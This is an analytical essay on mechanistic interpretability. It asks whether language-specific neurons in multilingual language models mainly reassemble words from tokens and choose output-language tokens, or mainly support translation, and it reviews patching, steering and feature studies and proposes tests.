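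In the late layers, the distribution of language neurons only partly matches the stages of inference. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth, which in LLaMA-2 70B would be layer 68. But that model has relatively few language neurons there, between the hump around layer 60 and the steep rise at the end. The rise coincides better with suppression neurons, which would suggest that late language neurons partly work by lowering the logits of other languages' tokens. This comparison is rough, because Lad and colleagues didn't study LLaMA-2. They also looked for neurons that strongly affect a few tokens, so their method could miss a neuron that slightly raises the logits of thousands of German tokens.

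English and Chinese clearly use different tokens, but related languages with the same alphabet differ much less. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate during training, includes correct translations that share some or even all of their tokens with the original word. If the vocabulary account is right, languages with more tokens in common should share more neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama 3.1, about three quarters of the language neurons of each. However, the two languages also have similar grammar, so their neurons would overlap even if they responded to the language itself rather than to its tokens.

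Chinese and Japanese are a better test, because they share many characters but aren't related. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the two languages' neurons overlap and suggested the shared characters as the reason. Kojima and colleagues, working with a small XGLM model, found only 27 shared neurons out of 2,000 for each language, fewer than for Chinese and French (93). These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kojima and colleagues' method isn't suited to finding shared neurons. It ranks neurons by how well they separate one language from all the others, so a neuron that fires equally for Chinese and Japanese ranks low.

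The step from vocabulary work to language neurons is the weakest, at least for the early layers. Tang and colleagues count a neuron only if it fires on more than half of some language's tokens, which rules out a neuron for a single word such as "Trending". Even a neuron that fired on every byte token would fall short on the Chinese sentence about artificial intelligence, where only about a quarter of the tokens are bytes. So the neurons, as Elhage and colleagues described them, can't be the ones Tang and colleagues counted.

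This step could still hold in either of two ways. A neuron may fire strongly for one word and weakly for many others. Tang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Elhage and colleagues looked mainly at strong activations, so the same neuron might appear as a language neuron in the first study and a word neuron in the second. Alternatively, early language neurons might help with word assembly more generally, for example by signalling that the text is Chinese, so that more specialised neurons can combine the bytes correctly. But they would then be identifying the language, which would be just as useful under the translation account.

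In the late layers, the same threshold favours the vocabulary account. A neuron's output direction is fixed, so one that fires on more than half of all Chinese tokens can't be turning the concept of a flower into 花, since it also fires when the model is writing about taxes. It is much more likely to promote Chinese tokens in general. Harrasse and colleagues found late features of this kind, active on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. When they replaced one language's late features with another's, the logits of the new language's tokens rose considerably, though producing the exact word usually took further adjustments. Before the last layer, later neurons could also use the output of such features as a signal of which language to translate into.

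Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that vocabulary work would be enough to produce language neurons in the edge layers, not that it does produce them. Translation would also be enough. A model whose vocabulary contained every word of every language as a single token would have no words to assemble, but it could still need language-specific neurons to map "fleur" and 花 to the same concept. Many experiments can't separate the two causes. When Kojima and colleagues fixed language neurons at their typical values for a chosen language, the small XGLM model wrote in that language 88% of the time on average, up from 9%. This result fits both explanations, because raising the logits of French tokens would make a model write French, and so would telling it to translate into French.

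The argument also predicts an early cluster of language neurons in every multilingual model, since every model with a tokenizer has to assemble words, but many models lack one. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found an early peak in LLaMA-2 7B but not in the more multilingual models it tested. *Language Arithmetics* found few language neurons in the first half of Llama 3.1's layers. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times as large as LLaMA-2's, so it has fewer words to assemble, but it still has many. The missing cluster is equally a problem for the translation account, since these models also have to map many languages into a shared space.

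### All, most or part of the work

How serious these objections are depends on the version of the vocabulary account. In the most extreme version, edge language neurons only assemble words and select output tokens. The "die" neurons already make this hard to defend, unless detokenization includes identifying a word's language. With that definition, the vocabulary account would succeed by including part of the rival account.

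The most modest version of this view is that assembling words and choosing output tokens are part of a real translation. Hardly anyone would disagree, since Wendler and colleagues and Tang and colleagues already allow for such work in their versions of the translation account. If that were the whole claim, the two accounts would describe the same process and differ only in emphasis.

An interesting intermediate version of this view is that vocabulary work is most of what language neurons do. Translation could still happen in the edge layers, but language neurons would have little to do with it. Harrasse and colleagues offer some reason to take this seriously. Where the tokenizer left words intact, the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning in different languages. That is a step towards a shared space, and it happens before word assembly could be complete in a language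 whose words are split into more tokens. But the features that made these links were multilingual, while the early features specific to one language often just represented a particular token. Tezuka and Inoue's early transfer neurons were also mostly unselective, so units other than language neurons may do most of the mapping into a shared space.

"Most" can refer to the number of neurons or to their effect, and the two can lead to different conclusions, as they did for the German neurons in Pythia 70M. The answer may also differ between the first and last layers. So far, the case for vocabulary work is stronger in the last layers, because a neuron there that fires on half of a language's tokens can do little else.

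### Where the predictions differ

Deciding between the accounts requires changing the tokens while keeping the language fixed, or the reverse. Comparing languages with different fragmentation is the easiest test but the least conclusive, because the most fragmented languages tend to be far from English and to have little training text. *Language Arithmetics* reports 1,492 language neurons for Tibetan in Llama 3.1, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, well above the numbers for languages in Latin script. That fits the vocabulary account, except that most of these neurons are in late layers, where the model doesn't assemble words. The order is reversed in LLaMA-2 70B, where Spanish has 6,154 language neurons and French 6,082, compared with 5,216 for Japanese and 5,153 for Chinese. These figures fit neither the vocabulary account, since the tokenizer breaks many Chinese and Japanese characters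 into bytes, nor the translation account, since French and Spanish are much closer to English and should need less translation.

A cleaner test is to split the same text into tokens in different ways, which changes the amount of word assembly but keeps the language and meaning fixed. *LangMAP* (2026) explains that one vocabulary usually allows several token sequences for the same string, and that a tokenizer may, for example, choose the shortest sequence or always take the longest token that fits. Very unusual splits could disrupt the model in other ways, so a good experiment would also check that it still interprets the text correctly.

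Writing a language such as Hindi in Latin letters (romanization) replaces nearly all the tokens but keeps the words and grammar. Byte-level models have only the 256 possible bytes and a few special markers as tokens, so they have to assemble almost every word in every language. French and English use nearly the same bytes, so at the output there are hardly any specifically French tokens whose logits a neuron could raise. The predictions below are for the version of each account in which word assembly, or output-token selection, is most of what edge language neurons do.

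| Test | Vocabulary account | Translation account |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with different fragmentation, but similar training data and distance from English | More fragmented languages have more early language neurons | Fragmentation makes little difference |
| The same text, split into tokens in different ways | Activity of early language neurons changes with the split | Activity stays much the same as long as the model recognises the words |
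| The same language in a different script | Mostly different neurons at both ends | Largely the same neurons, except where the model first reads the new spelling |
| Output vectors of late language neurons | They directly raise the logits of many of the language's tokens, whatever the topic | They act mainly through later neurons that find the right word for a concept |
| Byte-level models | Early language neurons spread over more layers, and late ones become rarer for languages that share an alphabet | Both clusters remain |

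## Whether early language neurons assemble words from tokens

Early language neurons can be assembling words only if the model assembles words in the layers where those neurons are, and the neurons help it do so. There is good evidence that models assemble words in early layers, and researchers understand much of how they do it. But no direct evidence shows that language neurons are involved, and several findings suggest that most of them aren't.

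### How a model puts a word back together

A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into un, h and appiness. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, showed that a model often combines such tokens into one vector for the whole word, at the position of the word's last token. They took the residual stream at that position from one layer of LLaMA-2 7B and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, in the place where the word would normally be. If the model wrote "unhappiness", the vector must have contained the whole word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model correctly repeated 64% of the English words that the tokenizer had split. For 22.6% of them, no layer's vector worked, so the model may not assemble every word, or it may store some in a form that this test misses.

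Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which parts of LLaMA-2 7B assemble words from tokens. They artificially split English words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "table" into ta and ble. They measured success by the cosine similarity, just before the last layer, between the model's vectors for the split word and the intact word. This similarity predicts behaviour well. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The model assembles "advanced" from ad and vanced, but when the word is split into advance and d, it continues with "raft" or "iet", as if the d were the start of "draft" or "diet".

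Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a token. Some pairs share the last token. For example, po and or give a good vector for "poor" (a similarity of 0.91), but err and or give a bad one for "error" (0.48). Other pairs share the first token, so fo and lder work for "folder", but fo and od fail for "food". They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

If only the first token differs, any difference between the two runs at "or" must have arrived through attention, because nothing else moves information between positions. Busigin and Pinter therefore used activation patching. They copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, one layer at a time, and checked how close the final vector came to "poor":

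share of gap closed = (similarity after copying − similarity before) ÷ (similarity in the successful run − similarity before)

Copying the attention output of the second layer (Layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. This closed 53% of the gap to the successful runs, which averaged 0.91, and was the most for any single component. Copying from the first layer had no effect. The second-layer effect is mostly word assembly rather than something early attention always does, since by a comparable measure the same copy closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

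In pairs that share the first token but differ in the last, copying the second layer's attention output closes only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closes 53%. Some of that effect may come from information about the last token, such as "lder", that the MLP would supply after any first token. But the MLP output also depends on the first token. In pairs that differ only in the first token, copying the MLP output closes up to 28% of the gap, with the largest effect in the third layer.

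Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal about the earlier token and the MLP combines that signal with the current token. The signal comes mainly from three attention heads and points only very weakly towards the intact word, with an average cosine of about 0.05. Language neurons are part of the MLP, so they could take part only in the combining.

The attention half of this process is visible even in a model's weights. Kamoda and colleagues split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into parts that depend on the tokens, on their positions or on both. The part that depends only on the two tokens is proportional to

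eᵢ W eⱼ

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of the current token and an earlier one, and W is a matrix that belongs to the attention head. They could calculate this for every pair of tokens without running any text through the model. For the token "iens", one head gave its highest score out of 50,257 tokens to "sap" and its second-highest to "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". The parts that depend on position favour nearby tokens, which also helps. But the same head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it seems to have learned which tokens often occur together, whether or not they form a word.

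Words with more tokens take more layers to assemble. In LLaMA-2 7B, the vector at the last token closed 80% of the gap by the third layer for two-token words, by the sixth for three-token words and by the seventh for six-token words. Most of the extra depth therefore comes with the third token. Busigin and Pinter found that tokens in the middle of a word pass on information about the first token, each during its own window of two or three layers.

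Mehta and colleagues found a similar step-by-step process in Qwen3, using Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test. For the name Layla, split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la", the vector at "ay" already represented "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" represented the whole name by the fifth. They saw this gradual merging in several of the fourteen languages they tested, from English to Gujarati. The merging matters most for languages whose words are split into many tokens, such as Odia.

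LLaMA-2 7B can also assemble words in Arabic. Kaplan and colleagues turned the vectors of assembled Arabic words into new vocabulary entries, using a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. When one of these words came next in a text, the model predicted the new whole-word token 40.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the original model predicting the word's first token.

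### The layers match only in part

The depth initially appears to fit the vocabulary account very well. In LLaMA-2 7B, word assembly begins in the second layer, and in LLaMA-2 70B the second layer has by far the most language neurons. The two models have the same tokenizer and the same method of representing token positions. That method was the only property that predicted how early assembly happened in the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. Models that represent relative positions by rotating vectors, as LLaMA-2 does, needed only the first two to four layers to assemble two-token words, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed the first six to eleven.

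Still, Busigin and Pinter studied English words in a 32-layer model, while Tang and colleagues used an 80-layer model, and nearly all the language neurons they counted belong to other languages. The match is also limited to one layer, because LLaMA-2 70B has few language neurons in the layers that follow. If early language neurons did most of the assembling, they should be common for several more layers, particularly for Chinese and Japanese characters that the tokenizer splits into bytes. The larger model may assemble words in fewer layers than the smaller one, but it would have to do nearly all of this in one layer.

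BLOOM 7B is a more serious problem for the vocabulary account, because it assembles words without having an early cluster of language neurons. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP play the same roles in this model as in the other eleven. It needed six of its 30 layers to assemble two-token words and eighteen to assemble four-token words. Because assembly takes more layers in BLOOM, the neurons involved might be too spread out to form a peak, and Busigin and Pinter tested only English. Still, word assembly clearly doesn't have to produce an early cluster.

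Results from the Llama 3 family support the same conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B also recovers whole words that have been artificially split, but *Language Arithmetics* reports only modest peaks of language neurons in the first half of Llama 3.1, around layers 3–4 and 8–9.

### Early features that stand for single tokens

Harrasse and colleagues provide the best evidence that early language-specific units deal with vocabulary. In their four 12-layer models, English made up 20% to 90% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally.

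Their replacement for the MLPs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which only a few features are active at a time. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

imitated MLP output at layer m = sum over layers l ≤ m of D(l→m) z(l), plus a constant

Here z(l) is the list of feature activations at layer l, and D(l→m) is a matrix that converts them into a contribution to layer m. Harrasse and colleagues measured how multilingual a feature is by calculating the entropy of the languages in the 100 short sequences that activated it most strongly.

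Single-token features were most common in the first layer, where a feature's strongest activations usually came from the same token, and were less common in the next two layers. If such a token occurs only in French text, its feature will look specific to French, as the vocabulary account predicts.

The tokens are less useful in Arabic. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English, and Harrasse and colleagues judged 89% of the Arabic pieces to be meaningless, compared with 58% of the English ones. The word al-radar ("the radar"), for example, became al-r, ad and ar. The model needed the first four of its 12 layers to reassemble such words, but it could already link intact words across languages in the first layer. So assembly can delay the shift to a shared space, even in a model whose tokenizer and training text are balanced across languages.

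After further training on Arabic or German, the logit lens showed more assembled words in the early layers, but after further training on Chinese it showed fewer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on memorization for Chinese. If so, the amount of assembly may differ between languages for reasons other than fragmentation.

These results support the vocabulary account for features but don't carry over easily to language neurons. Harrasse and colleagues' measure depends on a feature's strongest activations and ignores how often it fires. When they used a large sample of ordinary text instead, early features looked more multilingual, and the two measures differed most in the earliest layers. They think this is because features that mainly stand for one token also fire on some unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues selected their neurons with a very different test, which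 a single-token feature would fail.

Their smallest models, which had four layers and were trained on children's stories in the same five languages, also cast doubt on the word-assembly explanation. These models had to assemble words too, but their early layers were no more language-specific than their later ones. This is weak evidence, because four layers may be too few for separate stages to develop, but it agrees with the result for BLOOM.

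### Neurons that fire too often

Tang and colleagues' firing-rate threshold, 51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B, rules out both detectors for particular words and a general detector of completed words, which would fire only at the last token of a word that the tokenizer has split. Every such word has at least one other token, so these last tokens make up at most half of a text.

A neuron could pass if it fired at every token that continues a word. If a language averages f tokens per word, and we ignore punctuation, the share of tokens that continue a word is

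1 − 1/f

This is greater than 51.5% only if f is above about 2.06. Arabic in Harrasse and colleagues' models would be just below that threshold, at 49%. French is probably below it in LLaMA-2, because the tokenizer kept more than half of Wendler and colleagues' French test words whole, and the short words common in French text tend to be single tokens. Yet French has more language neurons than Chinese or Japanese in the 70B model. Most of these French neurons must also fire on tokens where there is nothing to join.

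A defender of the vocabulary account can reply that many neurons might assemble words together, without detectors for individual words. Each neuron would contribute a little to many words, so it would fire often but weakly, and only the neurons' combined activity would identify a word.

Kaplan and colleagues' results make this reply plausible. They found that LLaMA-2 7B recovered 93% of artificially split words in at least one layer, and 66% of words split by a typo. The model has probably rarely seen many of these token sequences in training, so it's unlikely to have a dedicated neuron for each, and a more general way of combining tokens would explain the results better.

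Busigin and Pinter appear to offer more direct support. They multiplied the second layer's MLP output by different factors. The similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output removed to 0.95 at its normal strength, then declined as they increased the output further. They argue that looking up stored words would have produced a sudden jump, so the MLP must combine tokens continuously.

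The experiment doesn't establish this, because Busigin and Pinter changed the MLP's output after its neurons had already fired. Even if a single neuron accounted for the MLP's entire effect on "poor", halving the MLP's output would halve that neuron's contribution, and the similarity would still change smoothly. Finding out how many neurons share the effect would require changing them one at a time or in small groups. Busigin and Pinter traced the attention signal to individual heads, but their MLP results concern whole layers.

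Older work shows that early layers can contain highly specialised neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, in which an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. They looked for neurons that fire almost every time one of a few tokens appears and almost never otherwise. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of them, all in the first half of its layers. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Together the neurons covered more than 10,000 tokens, with largely different tokens in each layer. They also found similar neurons for sequences of two or three tokens, which is closer to word assembly.

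Unlike Tang and colleagues' language neurons, these neurons fire rarely, even when weak activations count as firing. More than 80% of the single-token detectors also write against the token that triggers them, which helps remove it from the residual stream. This could help a model replace a piece of a word with the whole word, though Voita and colleagues explain it as part of the change from representing the current token to predicting the next one. OPT has a different activation function from LLaMA-2, which may make such selective detectors more likely in OPT. But at least in OPT, a firing-rate filter would exclude some of the neurons that process particular tokens.

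The larger problem with the reply is that it explains why assembly neurons might fire often, but not why they would fire mostly for one language. French, Spanish and English share an alphabet and many tokens, so a general mechanism for combining tokens should be useful in all three. For Chinese, the tokens themselves could explain the selectivity, since hardly any of them occur in French text. For French, the neurons would need a separate signal of which language the text is in. A neuron that simply represents that signal would also pass Tang and colleagues' test, without assembling anything.

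### Signalling the language

The German neuron in Pythia 70M is an example of how such a signal might help, because later neurons for common three-token sequences depend on it. Quirke and colleagues followed it and the later neurons through training. The model learned to predict these sequences early, at about the same time as it learned to detect German, but at first it could predict them without the German neuron and came to rely on it only gradually. By the end of training, fixing the neuron's activation at its average for English more than doubled the model's loss on these sequences.

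Quirke and colleagues suggest that the German signal reduces interference. A model has to recognise far more token sequences than it has neurons, so a neuron for a German sequence may also respond slightly to unrelated English text. Making the neuron depend on the German signal would prevent some of these mistaken responses. The same signal would help the "die" neurons that Elhage and colleagues found.

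This role fits the firing rates much better than assembly does. A neuron that signals German should fire on most German tokens, whether or not they belong to split words, and on few tokens in other languages. But such a signal would be useful under both accounts, so finding these neurons wouldn't show which one is right.

The evidence from Pythia is also limited, because the German neuron is past the middle of a six-layer model and so isn't an early neuron. Quirke and colleagues also chose sequences where the neuron had a large effect, and they measured how well the model predicted the next token, not whether it had assembled a word. Still, given how often the early neurons in LLaMA-2 fire, their main function seems most likely to be signalling the language.

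### The missing experiment

No one appears to have switched off early language neurons and measured whether the model can still assemble words. Tang and colleagues tested text prediction and answer quality, and Zhao and colleagues tested reading comprehension, but all of these can get worse even if the model still assembles words correctly.

The closest precedent is an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues on English words in LLaMA-2 7B. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs at "ing" that pointed to the whole word. These occurred in about 5% of the layers. With these outputs removed, the logit lens could recover 18% of the words, down from 85%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect. That comparison is partly circular, because they chose the outputs for pointing to the word and then checked whether the residual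 stream still pointed to it without them.

A second test avoids this problem. Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked the model for each country's capital. Accuracy was 88% with all MLP outputs in place, 74% after they removed random ones and 41% after they removed those that pointed to the country's name. So the MLPs help assemble words, and later processing depends on this. But the experiment removed the outputs of whole layers and didn't test language neurons.

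This approach would be fairly simple to combine with Busigin and Pinter's. LLaMA-2 7B is a suitable model because it has an early peak of language neurons and researchers already know how it assembles English words. Chinese is a suitable language because the same character can enter the model in two ways. For example, 花 ("flower") has its own token, but one can also feed it to the model as the bytes E8, 8A and B1. The experimenter would switch off the Chinese neurons in the first few layers. To test assembly, they would then compare the vector for the three bytes with the vector for the single token. To test the mapping into a shared space, they would compare the single token's vector with that of the English word "flower" in the middle layers.

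As a control, the experimenter should switch off other neurons in the same layers that fire about as often and have outputs of about the same size. Randomly chosen neurons would mostly be less active, so almost any selected group would look important compared with them.

A further step would separate both jobs from signalling the language by holding each neuron at its average activation for Chinese text instead of setting it to zero. The model would still receive a constant signal that the text is Chinese, but the neurons could no longer carry information about particular words.

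| Main job of the early Chinese neurons | Three bytes compared with one token, neurons off | 花 compared with "flower", neurons off | Neurons held at their Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling words | Much less similar | Little change | Damage remains |
| Mapping words into a shared space | Little change | Much less similar | Damage remains |
| Signalling the language | May be less similar | May be less similar | Most of the damage disappears |

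French would be a useful second case, since its tokens overlap much more with those of English.

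## Whether late language neurons select tokens of the target language

Late language neurons could select tokens of the target language in two ways. When a model is writing French, they could raise the logits of French tokens in general, which would keep the model from choosing the right word in English. This alone would not turn the concept of a flower into "fleur". To do that, and to keep the model from choosing the wrong French word, the neurons would have to raise the logit of the particular French token that fits.

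### Output-vocabulary pressure

A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with the token's row of the unembedding, uₜ, so a neuron with activation n and output vector w directly adds

n (w · uₜ)

to the logit of token t, again ignoring the final rescaling.

The training loss determines which additions help. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Its gradient with respect to the final residual stream x is

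∂L/∂x = Σₜ (pₜ − δₜ) uₜ

where pₜ is the predicted probability of token t, and δₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves x in the opposite direction: towards the row of the correct token and away from the rows of the other tokens, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. This is output-vocabulary pressure, the demand that late layers write in directions that raise the right tokens' logits.

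The pressure is simplest for neurons in the last layer, because no later layer can use their output. Under plain gradient descent, each training step changes such a neuron's output vector by a multiple of this gradient, so the total change from training is a weighted sum of unembedding rows. In practice, developers use optimisers that also rescale each coordinate of the update. In earlier layers, the gradient also includes terms for the later neurons and attention heads that use the neuron's output.

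Suppose a last-layer neuron fires mainly on French text, for whatever reason. Nearly all of its training then comes from positions where the correct token is French. Its output vector should move towards the unembedding rows of common French tokens and away from those of any English tokens the model wrongly predicts there. So the neuron should end up promoting French whether or not it has anything to do with meaning. The German neuron that Quirke and colleagues found in Pythia 70M has this profile, although it isn't in the last layer.

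### Raising a language or choosing a word

Suppose a model has only four tokens in its vocabulary, two of them French. It is writing French and the correct next token is "fleur", but "flower" has the highest logit. Late neurons then add 3 to the logits of both French tokens.

| | flower | fleur | tree | arbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.6% |
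| Logit after | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability after | 26% | 70% | 1% | 3% |

The model now writes "fleur". But "fleur" is still about 20 times as likely as "arbre" ("tree"), because the ratio depends only on the difference between their logits, which is still 3. The neurons made the output French without affecting which French word was most likely.

The loss splits the same way:

−ln p(fleur) = −ln p(French) − ln p(fleur, given French)

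The loss is 2.18 = 2.13 + 0.05 before the addition and 0.36 = 0.31 + 0.05 after it. Adding the same amount to every French token's logit can remove the first part of the loss but can't change the second. Further additions also reduce the loss less as p(French) rises, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a common addition is p(French) − 1, which goes from −0.88 to −0.27 in this example.

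The starting point resembles what Wendler and colleagues saw when LLaMA-2 70B translated into Chinese, where the English word stayed ahead until layer 70 of 80. But in the example "fleur" already leads "arbre", and some part of the model has to produce that lead, possibly the unembedding. If the unembedding rows for "flower" and "fleur" share a component that represents the concept, a vector for the concept will raise both words, and adding a general French direction will be enough to make "fleur" the top token. The late neurons would then complete the translation without storing any French words, because the unembedding would link the concept to the word, and the translation and vocabulary accounts would describe the same step.

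A neuron that fires on most French tokens can't select a particular word just by firing, but several hundred such neurons could jointly select "fleur" if each fires slightly more strongly for some words than for others. One can test this by fixing each of these neurons at a constant value, which keeps any general push towards French but removes all the information they carry about particular words.

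### Holding language neurons constant

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, although their aim was to test whether stronger language neurons would improve performance. They used LAPE to find neurons for 18 languages in six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 families. They averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence in its language, then fixed the neuron at the highest of these averages, whatever the input.

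The models then translated English sentences. One prompt named the target language, while the other only asked for a translation "into the target language". The table gives BLEU scores for the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target language | Not named, normal | Not named, neurons fixed | Named, normal | Named, neurons fixed |
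|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| Indonesian | 0.5 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Italian | 0.4 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| Portuguese | 0.6 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.2 |
| Russian | 4.8 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 13.4 |

When the prompt doesn't name French, fixing the French neurons at constant values has most of the effect that naming French would have. These values carry no information about which word comes next, so the rest of the model must be determining the specific words.

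The last two columns are even more informative because the model is already proficient in the language, so fixing the neurons mainly removes the normal variation in their activations. If that variation determined the output words, translation should have become much worse. But the French score fell by just 1.4 points, the Indonesian and Portuguese scores rose slightly, and only Russian lost a substantial share of its score, perhaps because the fixed values were too high. The neurons came from all layers, so the result isn't specific to late ones, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that late language neurons select the output words.

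Fixing the neurons worked this well in Qwen2.5 7B but not in Gemma 2 9B. When the prompt didn't name the language, it raised Qwen's French score from 13.8 to 28.2, but Gemma's only from 0.6 to 4.5, compared with 41.9 when the prompt named French. When the prompt did name French, fixing the neurons lowered Gemma's score by about four points.

Rahmanisa and colleagues also measured steering more directly, using questions about facts with answers in 15 languages. For an English question and French neurons, they calculated

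shift = [ln p(French answer) − ln p(English answer)] with neurons fixed − the same difference without

The score is the share of questions with a positive shift, and it averaged 92% across languages in the three smallest models. This shows that the neurons affect the choice of language, but the score counts even a tiny shift as a success. Setting English neurons to zero during Indonesian questions favoured the English answer in 84–100% of cases, probably because inactive neurons in these models often have slightly negative activations, so setting them to zero is a small increase.

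The score also compares two words for the same thing, so adding 3 to every French logit would score 100% without helping the model choose between "fleur" and "arbre".

One example of how far the answers moved is the prompt "Madrid is the capital city of", for which the unmodified model gave "Spain" a probability of 76%.

| Neurons fixed | Tokens ranked above the right answer's first token, before | After | Probability of "Spain", after |
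|---|---|---|---|
| French | 158 | 38 | 30.5% |
| Vietnamese | 301 | 1 | 24.3% |
| Russian | 15,090 | 20 | 37.6% |
| Chinese | 4,052 | 148 | 0.05% |
| Turkish | 74,128 | 2 | 5.8% |

"Spain" was still the most likely next token when the French, Vietnamese or Russian neurons were fixed. Fixing the Chinese neurons reduced its probability to almost zero, but 148 tokens still ranked above the start of the Chinese answer. That ranking may understate the effect, because the tokenizer began the answer with a space and a single byte of the character 西, and Chinese text rarely has a space there.

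The Turkish result is especially useful for distinguishing the choice of language from the choice of word. The Turkish name for Spain, İspanya, is split into the tokens İ, "span" and "ya". The large jump is for İ, a dotted capital letter that few languages other than Turkish use, so it mainly shows that the model was switching to Turkish. The next token, "span", starts to identify the country, and it was the most likely continuation after İ, with a probability of 19%. The fixed neurons could not have carried the information that the answer was Spain.

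Closely related languages are harder to separate. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, fixing the Malay neurons favoured the Malay answer over the English one in 98% of cases, but over the Indonesian one in only 48%. Those neurons seem to promote something Malay and Indonesian have in common, which could be their many shared tokens or a more general signal.

### Why steering doesn't reveal the route

A language neuron could change the output language to French by directly raising the logits of French tokens, or by causing later neurons to raise them. Steering experiments usually give the same result in both cases.

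Rahmanisa and colleagues fixed the neurons of Gemma 2 2B one layer at a time and found the largest effect in the 19th of its 26 layers. The effect was generally strong from the 15th layer until just before the last, and weak in the middle layers. But neurons in the first few layers could also steer the model fairly well. These are too early to select output tokens, so they probably work by changing what later layers do. Neurons in the 19th layer could do the same, because seven layers follow them. That layer is 73% of the way through the model, within the range where Qian and Scherrer found the target language emerging in other models.

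Results on XWinograd show that amplifying language neurons does more than raise the logits of one language. In this test, the model decides which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Both options are in the same language, so adding a constant to the logits of another language's tokens should have little effect on the choice. But when Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified neurons for a language other than the question's, accuracy fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points on average, depending on the model. Some of this drop may come from early neurons, since the researchers amplified neurons in all layers at once.

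Tang and colleagues had already steered LLaMA-2's output language by switching language neurons on and off, and suggested using this to correct the model's tendency to answer Chinese questions in English. The language of those answers needs to change more than their content, so making Chinese more likely in general could be enough. This result also doesn't show whether the neurons act on the logits directly.

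Their experiments on switching neurons off also suggest that the push isn't always specific to one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, switching off the Spanish neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the French answers from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French neurons did (2.50). The rating of the Chinese answers fell less, from 4.30 to 3.51. As with Swedish and Danish, either shared tokens or similar grammar could explain this.

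### What late language features promote

Two studies of features come closer to showing the route. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the late features that fire on at least half of a language's tokens were inactive mostly at the beginning of a text, where French, English and German are hard to tell apart. This suggests that they detect the language, since features that detect particular words wouldn't depend on position in this way.

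They traced the information in these late features and found that much of it came from early features and the token embeddings. They describe the late features as reading the language linearly from these sources. The tracing method partly guarantees this linearity, because it holds attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed. The links back to early layers are still useful evidence. They suggest that information about the language can travel separately from the content, so the model doesn't have to work out the language again from the concepts in the middle layers.

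Harrasse and colleagues' feature swaps support the distinction between choosing a language and choosing a word, because they changed the language more easily than they produced the exact word. The researchers took the new language's activations from a translation of the same prompt, so these could have carried information about the right word as well as the language. Even so, the swap alone was usually not enough to produce that word.

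It's less clear how specific these features are. To count as specific to French, a feature must fire on at least 3% of all tokens, and at least half of the text sequences that activate it must be French. In the balanced model, a feature that fired only on French would have to fire on at least 15% of French tokens. By this definition, two languages could share a feature only if each accounted for exactly half of its sequences. But Harrasse and colleagues report that languages share 77–89% of their specific features, so they must have calculated the overlap differently from how they describe it.

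Their fine-tuning experiment fits the idea that late layers are shaped by the need to choose tokens in the right language. After further training on Arabic, German or Chinese, features changed most in the late layers. In the last layer, the features that changed most shifted towards the language of the new training text. But the models also had to get better at predicting the text's content, so the experiment doesn't isolate token selection.

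Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, directly examined the tokens that language features promote. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few active features, each with a fixed direction. They used autoencoders for the MLP outputs of all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which had about two million features in total. They selected features that fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one of 15 languages, and less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 features met these criteria, mostly in the middle and late layers.

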